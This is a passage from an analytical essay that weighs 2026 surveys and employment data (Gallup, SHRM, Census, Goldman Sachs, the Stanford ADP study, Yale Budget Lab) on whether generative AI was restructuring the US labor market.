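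Use was again low in clerical jobs with high exposure. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, although one exposure measure predicted 61%. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors probably limited their use. Employers that began a restructuring with office clerks would have had to start with some of the people who used AI less than expected, or with systems that ran without them.

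The survey's respondents come from a commercial online panel and are not a random sample. The researchers checked the results against government surveys and found that employment, hours and earnings matched closely. They regard their adoption rates as a lower bound, since people may not notice AI built into other software.

### Saved hours, and tasks workers used to do alone

Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported estimates from the same survey that workers spent 6.3% of all work hours using generative AI in May and saved time equal to 2.2% of all work hours. If AI users work the same hours on average as other workers, they spent about 14% of their working time using AI and saved about 5%, or two hours in a 40-hour week.

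The Census Bureau got a similar answer when it asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, and 30% said three hours or more. Another 10% had saved no time, and 3% had needed extra time. So about 61% of these users, or roughly 23% of all workers, had saved at least an hour.

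Lazer and colleagues surveyed 20,275 workers between 21 June and 11 August and found a higher share, 33%. In their survey, 9% of workers estimated that AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. But the Census Bureau's results imply that only about 6% of workers saved more than four hours in a week in March, so the 9% looks high even allowing for a few months of growth.

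SHRM asked the question closest to the one behind the 20%, and found that 49% of workers now relied on AI for tasks they used to do alone. In the March survey, only 27% of people who used AI for work said it now did part of their job. SHRM's wording is much looser, because someone who used to write reports alone and now asks a chatbot for suggestions relies on AI for the task but still does it. The 49% also probably covers only people with AI at their workplace, since SHRM asked only 2,030 such workers many of its questions.

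The group with AI at work could range from the 33% who used AI for work at an organization that had introduced it to the 47% whose organization had introduced it. If everyone outside that group would have said no, the 49% corresponds to between 16% and 23% of all workers. This is higher than the March estimate of 11%, as expected from the looser question. SHRM's sample also came from an online panel, and SHRM did not weight it to match the workforce.

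Workers who saved time did not necessarily have less to do. In SHRM's survey, more than three in five workers said the volume of their work had increased, and 54% said the pace had picked up since AI arrived. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers at places where almost everyone used AI said their employer now expected more work from them, compared with 25% at places where only a few people used it. That gap may exist because busy workplaces adopted AI sooner, but none of these findings suggest the shrinking supply of work for humans that Wilkins had inferred from the March survey.

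Gallup's latest results, from November, are consistent with a change in the mix of tasks. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spent less time searching and writing than before they used AI, while most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort.

### Workers' own jobs and everybody else's

In April, the Philadelphia Fed published a survey that asked 2,632 employed adults how far they agreed with two statements. Only 27% agreed that AI was affecting their "personal job and career opportunities", while 47% disagreed. But 63% agreed that it was affecting the job market overall, and 13% disagreed. The survey ran from 23 December 2025 to 12 January 2026, two months before the March survey.

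The two answers are compatible. If AI affected a quarter of workers, the other three-quarters could truthfully say that it affected the job market but not their own job. But they would know about the job market mainly from the news and other people, so the 27% is better evidence. That figure doesn't show whether AI helped or hurt, because a programmer who got better job offers thanks to AI and a translator who was losing clients would both agree. More people agreed than disagreed among executives and in information, professional and business services, where AI use is high, while far more disagreed in construction.

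The Groundwork poll found a similar but more alarming split. Asked to choose between two statements about the US economy, 67% of respondents chose the statement that AI in workplaces would make the worker experience worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers", while 30% chose the statement that AI would free up time and help with more challenging tasks. There was no middle option, and the first statement combined two different worries. Someone who expected heavier workloads but no job losses would still have had to choose it over the optimistic one.

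The news site NationofChange then shifted the worry from the economy to people's own jobs with its headline, *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse*. Ipsos had asked about respondents' own jobs separately. Only 6% of employed respondents said AI would replace their job, and 24% said it would make the job worse in some other way, while 34% expected it to improve their job and 34% expected no effect. The 67% also included job seekers, but they can't have changed it much because Ipsos weighted them to match the official unemployment rate.

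Estimates of how many workers fear losing their own job vary for similar reasons. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in September that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. In Gallup's February survey, 18% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years. Workers can worry that this "could" happen without thinking it likely, and can think it fairly likely without choosing the statement that it "will" happen, which 6% chose in the Ipsos survey. All three figures are consistent with SHRM's finding that 69% felt secure in their role.

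The seven-point rise is a real change in mood, since the same question was asked both times, a year apart. It may be a reasonable response to better AI. But people who expect to lose their jobs still have them, so these answers can't show that a restructuring was under way.

### What workers said about their employers

Some surveys that asked employees what was happening at their workplaces give Miailhe's reading more support. In Gallup's February survey, 23% of employees at organizations that had adopted AI said their employer was letting people go and reducing its workforce, compared with 16% at other organizations. But employees at AI adopters were also more likely to say their employer was hiring and expanding, by 34% to 28%. In both groups, reports of expansion exceeded reports of cuts by a similar margin.

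The balance was different at organizations with 10,000 or more employees, where 33% of employees at AI adopters reported a shrinking workforce and 30% a growing one. At organizations of the same size without AI, 23% reported a shrinking workforce and 36% a growing one. This matters because these employers account for a large share of jobs. But the comparison doesn't account for other differences between the two groups. Big technology companies, for instance, may have adopted AI early and cut staff for other reasons.

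SHRM asked workers whether their organization had restructured, meaning reorganized its departments, in the past 18 months. The share who said it had ranged from 31% at small organizations to 45% at large ones. Of those workers, 45%, or about 14% to 20% of everyone asked, said their employer had directly attributed the restructuring to AI. Within this group, 58% said specific tasks had been automated and 31% said entire roles had been eliminated. Reduced hours (42%) and hiring freezes (32%) were also common, and 31% of the restructurings had contributed to job loss.

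By these figures, 4% to 6% of the workers surveyed had seen job losses in a reorganization that their employer blamed on AI. This is the most direct evidence of lost jobs in any of these surveys, but it doesn't mean that 4% to 6% of workers had lost their jobs, since many colleagues can report the same cuts. SHRM suspects that employers sometimes use AI as "a convenient explanation" for cuts they make because of a weak economy.

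Other answers suggest that most employers had not gone so far. Only about one in ten employees at organizations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work was done there. Since 41% of employees worked at such organizations in February, that is about 4% of all employees, not counting those who agreed less strongly. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, which uses data from May, still places the benefits mainly in individual tasks.

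Most workers who used AI also seem to have had some say in whether they did. Ipsos asked the 512 people in the Groundwork poll who used AI at work at least a few times a month why they used it. It was only or mostly their own choice for 51%, only or mostly their employer's requirement for 14%, and a mix for 34%. That fits the impression from the March survey that many people had delegated tasks to AI on their own initiative. But this could change quickly, since the share of employees whose organization had introduced AI rose from 41% to 47% between Gallup's first two surveys of 2026.

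### The results as shares of all workers

Most of the surveys asked all workers, but some published shares of smaller groups. The table converts those to shares of all workers by assuming that nobody outside the group would have answered yes, as with the March estimate.

| Survey | What workers reported | Published figure | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for Groundwork, June | AI will make the worker experience worse in the US economy | 67% of workers and job seekers | About 67% |
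| Kemp of Gallup, second quarter | Uses AI in the job at least a few times a year | 52% of employees | 52% |
| Bick and colleagues, May | Uses generative AI for the job | 45% of workers aged 18 to 64 | 45% |
| SHRM, March–April | Uses AI for work | 41% of workers | 41% |
| U.S. Census Bureau, March | Used AI at work in the past week | 70% of workers who had used AI for a listed task | About 39% |
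| Lazer and colleagues, June–August | AI saves at least an hour a week | 33% of workers | 33% |
| Kemp of Gallup, second quarter | Uses AI in the job at least a few times a week | 30% of employees | 30% |
| Philadelphia Fed, December–January | AI is affecting own job and career opportunities | 27% of employed adults | 27% |
| U.S. Census Bureau, March | AI saved at least an hour in the past week | 61% of those who had used AI at work that week | About 23% |
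| SHRM, March–April | Relies on AI for tasks once done alone | 49%, probably of workers with AI at their workplace | About 16% to 23% |
| Kemp of Gallup, February | AI or automation is likely to eliminate own job within five years | 18% of employees | 18% |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos, March | AI now does part of the job | 20% of employed AI users | About 11% |
| Ipsos for Groundwork, June | AI will replace own job | 6% of employed respondents | 6% |
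| Kemp of Gallup, February | Strongly agrees that AI has transformed work at the organization | About 10% of employees at organizations with AI | About 4% |

Forecasts aside, the larger the change, the fewer workers reported it. About half of workers used AI at least occasionally, and three in ten used it most weeks. By the Census Bureau's count, fewer than a quarter saved an hour in a given week. One in nine said AI did part of their job, and perhaps one in 25 strongly agreed that it had transformed their workplace. The March estimate fits this pattern well.

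This favors the reading that jobs continued while their tasks changed, at least for most workers up to the summer. The main evidence against it comes from employees of very large organizations, who told Gallup about shrinking workforces, and from SHRM's reports of reorganizations.

### How far workers' own accounts can go

People are reasonably good at remembering whether they used a chatbot this week, but worse at estimating how much they used it. In SHRM's survey, workers with AI at their workplace said that on average 46% of their work involved AI assistance, whereas the estimate from the Real-Time Population Survey implies that users spend about 14% of their working time with AI. Part of the gap comes from SHRM's question, since a day spent on a report with ten minutes of help from a chatbot could count as a day of AI-assisted work. The rest probably comes from guesswork and differences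 between the samples.

Estimates of saved time are also uncertain because nobody knows how long the work would have taken without AI. Kemp mentions studies from four countries in which chief executives reported that AI had hardly affected productivity over three years, although many employees felt more productive. Workers may overestimate their savings, or they may really save time but spend it working more slowly or writing extra drafts until an employer reorganizes the work. Kemp's own explanation is closer to the second.

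Records of conversations with chatbots avoid some of these problems but have their own. Bick and colleagues compared their results with task measures from the chat logs of three AI companies and found that no two of the four sources agreed closely. For example, more than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations fell under editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations with 2.4% of workers. A lawyer editing a contract and a scientist editing a paper look alike in a chat log, but survey respondents can report their occupations.

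Most of these surveys, like Epoch AI's, left out people without work. The Groundwork poll included some, and NationofChange cites Groundwork's finding that 41% of unemployed respondents said AI had already had a negative effect on their field, compared with 28% of all respondents. At most 224 of the poll's 1,533 respondents were out of work, so the 41% has a margin of error of at least 6 points. Job applicants who get no reply also cannot know whether AI was the reason.

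## April to December 2026: whether employment data showed a restructuring

Through December 2026, employment data showed no broad loss of jobs to AI. They did show weakness in some office occupations and among workers in their early twenties, and economists disagree about how much of it AI caused. These data can test Miailhe's claim of a restructuring better than a survey of the employed can, because payroll records and job advertisements can show that jobs have disappeared, and the government's monthly household survey also interviews people who are out of work.

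### What a restructuring would change

Suppose AI takes over a fifth of the work of an insurer's 100 clerks. If the company dismisses 20 of them, the layoff rate rises, but if it leaves vacancies unfilled, only hiring falls. It could also shorten everyone's week, which would lower average hours, or offer new clerks less money, which would lower average pay. If the same 100 clerks handled 25% more claims instead, none of these figures would change.

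Across the economy, output would have to grow much less than that to protect every job. AI saved an estimated 2.2% of all work hours in May, according to the Real-Time Population Survey. If employers had turned all of that time into job cuts, about 3.5 million of roughly 160 million jobs would have gone, but about 2.2% more output would have been enough to keep them. If employers had cut hours instead, the average working week would be about 45 minutes shorter. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives the November average for private employers as 34.4 hours. Millions of people could therefore hand tasks to AI while total employment hardly changed.

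A survey of employed people would miss any dismissed clerks until they found another job, so it leaves out more displaced people when their job searches take longer. Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) that Goldman Sachs found displaced workers took about five weeks longer to find a job, with those aged 35 and over hit hardest.

### The net effect on the number of jobs

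Goldman Sachs' estimate of about 16,000 jobs lost to AI each month, which NBC News cited in April, is a net figure. According to the bank's *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), its economist Elsie Peng combined two scores for each occupation. One measures how easily AI could displace the workers. The other, developed by economists at the International Monetary Fund, measures how much AI could help them by doing some tasks while the job still needs human judgment or social skills. Insurance claims clerks and telephone operators are among the workers AI is most likely to replace, while judges and construction managers are among those it could help most.

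Peng estimated that over the previous year, AI had removed about 25,000 jobs a month through substitution and added about 9,000 through augmentation, a net loss of about 16,000 a month (Fortune, 2026). Peng also estimated that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. That is consistent with the net job losses, which add up to about 0.11% of the labor force over a year.

Augmentation in this sense means making workers more productive, whether or not they take on new tasks. Peng points out that it can also cut jobs, and that it adds them only if lower costs increase demand enough.

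The estimate depends heavily on the scores. If companies were cutting back on telephone operators for some other reason, the calculation could easily count those cuts as losses from AI. Peng thinks the true loss is probably smaller than 16,000, because the method doesn't fully count hiring for data center construction or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes.

Government figures make a loss of roughly this size plausible. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had identified 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, as exposed to AI. Employment in them fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). If they had kept pace with total employment, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs, or about 8,000 for each month of that year. Customer service representatives and certain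 secretaries and salespeople lost the most. Some of these occupations might have shrunk even without AI.

By June, Goldman Sachs estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affected, as Lichtenberg reported in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (2026). In December its economists instead counted layoffs that companies had attributed to AI. They found 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The count leaves out vacancies that employers stopped filling and includes any cuts for which AI was only a convenient explanation.

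Announcements like these are an erratic measure of how many jobs AI is replacing. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in May, a record, and only 1,265 in October, the lowest monthly figure of the year. The timing of a few large companies' decisions, and what they chose to say about them, probably explains more of the drop than any change in AI's ability to replace people.

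Goldman Sachs also found a statistically significant relationship between higher AI adoption in an industry and both weaker job growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. Its economist Sarah Dong wrote that the impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months", as Wilkins reported in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026). In August the bank had described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers.

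These results partly support Miailhe, because they suggest that AI had begun to shrink certain occupations. But 16,000 jobs a month is one job in 10,000, far fewer than a reader would have expected if they took "labor market restructuring" to mean the whole labor market.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The evidence of an effect is strongest for people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the payroll company ADP and reported a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

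The 16% is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that one young worker in six lost a job. The three Stanford economists compared employment in more and less exposed occupations, after removing changes that affected a whole firm in the same month. If a struggling retailer cut its young accountants and its young drivers by the same proportion, that would not add to the gap.

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen switched to a simpler comparison in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment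 of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

| Data up to | Gap after removing firm-wide changes | Simple gap |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | – |
| June 2026 | – | 19% |

The published figures of 13%, 16% and 19% therefore don't form a single series. By the simple measure, the gap did widen by four points in eleven months.

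The economists found that employers had mostly reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations were leaving or losing their jobs less often than before, and the rate had fallen at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. Base pay had hardly adjusted. Ahn and Carollo also found evidence of weaker hiring without extra job loss.

Employment fell most in occupations where people used AI to do tasks outright. The economists used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude, which separates automation, where the user asks Claude to carry out a task, from collaboration, where the user works on it with Claude. In occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation, job growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about ten percentage points lower. Occupations with more collaborative use showed no such decline, and their employment of workers over 40 grew slightly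 faster.

The most serious objection is that exposed jobs more often require a degree, so a slump in the market for graduates could look like an effect of AI. The economists tested several rival explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Explanation taken into account | Gap in job growth, ages 22–25 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |
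| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Work from home | 15.2 points | 9.0 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points | 10.4 points |
| All three | 8.0 points | 11.2 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Education explains about half, and the rest could be due to chance. This may mean that AI was not the main cause. But AI may also have hurt graduates because it is good at what they learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The economists found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence against a slump confined to graduates.

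Timing is another problem, because employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brookings also cites a study in which job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but from 2022 onward. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the position of exposed young workers had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a correction.

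The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and its gap is larger than the one in national surveys. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be behind the weak market because unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees. Neither result fully rebuts the Stanford study of ADP data. Official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't counted in any occupation.

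Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them. The results are still better evidence for Miailhe's claim than the 20% figure, and the version reporting 16% had been public for five months when he spoke. They concern the number of people in certain jobs, which is part of what restructuring means, but they cover a small part of the labor market. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the exposed occupations. If the whole 19% gap represented real job losses, total employment in the sample would be about 1.2% lower than otherwise. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

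### Occupations, vacancies and layoffs across the economy

A restructuring could leave the total number of jobs unchanged if, say, new jobs for electricians building data centers offset lost jobs for claims clerks. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs linked to data centers have grown by 319,000 more since 2022 than the wider construction trend would suggest. Finding such a shift requires looking at how workers are distributed across occupations.

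The Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale, has tracked AI's effect on US employment since 2025. Members of the team wrote for Brookings that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had hardly changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reported that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had started before AI was in wide use. In an edition of the analysis that Fortune (2026) covered in February, people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer than before. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment.

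This is fairly strong evidence against a restructuring of the whole labor market, but it could miss a smaller one. The dissimilarity index, ½ × Σ|s₁ − s₀|, is a standard measure of change in the mix of occupations, where s₀ and s₁ are an occupation's share of all workers before and after. If clerks fall from 10% to 9% of workers and nurses rise from 5% to 6%, the index is one percentage point. A year of losses at Goldman Sachs' rate of 16,000 a month, all in exposed occupations, would move it by about 0.1 points, which would probably be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes. The index would not move at all if employers hired experienced clerks instead of young ones, or if every clerk kept the job but half its tasks changed.

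The government's household survey has a much smaller sample than ADP's records, and Brookings notes that this limits what it can show about narrow age groups at each level of AI exposure. If the survey showed no effect on young workers, that would therefore be weak evidence against the Stanford result.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, looked for an effect on vacancies and layoffs. They used difference-in-differences, the method of the Danish study, but instead of splitting workers into two groups they treated each occupation as having received a larger or smaller dose of AI. In simplified form, their equation is

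outcome = occupation effect + month effect + β × (exposure × after November 2022) + error.

The occupation effect removes lasting differences between occupations, such as builders losing jobs more often than lawyers. The month effect removes changes that happened to every occupation at once, such as a recession. β then measures the extra change after ChatGPT's release for each additional unit of exposure. The method works only if occupations with different exposure would have followed the same path without ChatGPT.

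Hartley and colleagues estimated that for every ten percentage points of AI adoption predicted by an occupation's exposure, job postings fell by 2.7% and the share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither change was statistically significant.

They conclude that their data rule out anything close to large-scale displacement. This seems right for the period they cover, but the margins of error leave room for serious harm. Postings could have fallen by up to about 8%, and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month could have risen by up to 0.37 percentage points, a third of its usual level of around 1.1%. The two studies are compatible, because Goldman Sachs' 16,000 jobs a month would be about 0.01% of all workers, far too few for this design to detect.

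In one check, however, Hartley and colleagues replaced their exposure measure with Anthropic's and found a statistically significant 11% fall in postings. They distrust this result because Anthropic's measure draws on actual use, and companies already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI. The objection is reasonable, though actual use is arguably what one would most like to measure.

The data on job postings end in February 2025 and the data on job loss end in November 2025, months before Miailhe spoke. They suggest that no large restructuring had started by those dates, but they can't show whether one started in 2026, when AI was much better.

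### Workers' fears and the jobs they had lost

Hartley and colleagues also asked workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. Unlike the other "one in five" figures, this is an average of probabilities. People who used AI at work gave an average of 25%, and those who didn't gave 18%. Among non-users, 53% put their own risk below 5%. Workers who used AI for more hours a week gave higher estimates, even within the same broad occupation.

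If the average were right, about 32 million people would lose their jobs to AI in two years, or 1.3 million a month. Nothing in the employment data comes close to that. But it is too early to call the fears wrong, though the paper's abstract comes close to doing so when it says they "are not borne out". The researchers first asked all workers the question in March 2026, so the two years run until March 2028.

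In *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, the sociologist Jeff Dixon describes his survey, which asked about the past instead. YouGov questioned 1,250 employed adults between 30 July and 4 August 2026. About 3% reported losing a job to AI since 2023, about 6% reported getting a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% reported receiving a promotion they linked to AI.

Dixon was surprised that so few had lost a job, but 3% is high compared with the other evidence. It would be about 4.8 million workers, 23 times the number of layoffs that companies have attributed to AI. Goldman Sachs' figure of 25,000 jobs lost a month, before subtracting any gains, would add up to only about 1.1 million since the start of 2023. The 3% represents about 38 respondents, so a dozen careless answers would change it substantially. Dixon also acknowledges that people who lose a job can't always know whether AI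 was the reason. Still, the figure is small next to ordinary turnover. Hartley and colleagues cite a 16% rate of job loss for any reason in a single year.

Subtracting the 3% from the 6% doesn't show that AI creates more jobs than it destroys, because all of Dixon's respondents had jobs. People who had lost a job to AI therefore appear only if they had found another, whereas most people who had found a new kind of job were presumably still working.

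The missing group is probably not enormous. In November, 6.9 million people in the country were unemployed. If a tenth of them had lost their last job to AI, including them would raise Dixon's 3% by about 0.4 points. People who had given up looking for work would add to that, but nobody knows how many of them blame AI. The survey mainly shows that workers rarely report the kind of change Miailhe described. The promotions fit at least as well with jobs that continue and change.

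### The job market in December

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and the government lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Job growth averaged 71,000 a month in 2026. If AI was reducing job growth by 11,000 a month, as Goldman Sachs estimated in June, growth without that effect would have been about 82,000, which is still slow.

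A shortage of workers could explain much of the slowdown. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November, and the labor force had shrunk by 1 million in a year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that the average growth of the last three months, 47,000 jobs a month, was enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration was near zero (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). Large-scale displacement should leave more people looking for work. Some displaced workers may have stopped looking and left the labor force, but the monthly figures don't identify them.

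The pay data is no clearer. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker could buy slightly less. Because the wage figure is an average for the whole private sector, it can't show whether AI held wages down in the occupations most exposed to it.

Low unemployment may also have delayed the layoffs that would reveal a restructuring. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers displaced by automation, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). An insurer that no longer needs 20 of its clerks may keep them while business is good and dismiss them in the next recession. Employment data would then show the restructuring years after the clerks had told a pollster that AI was doing part of their job.
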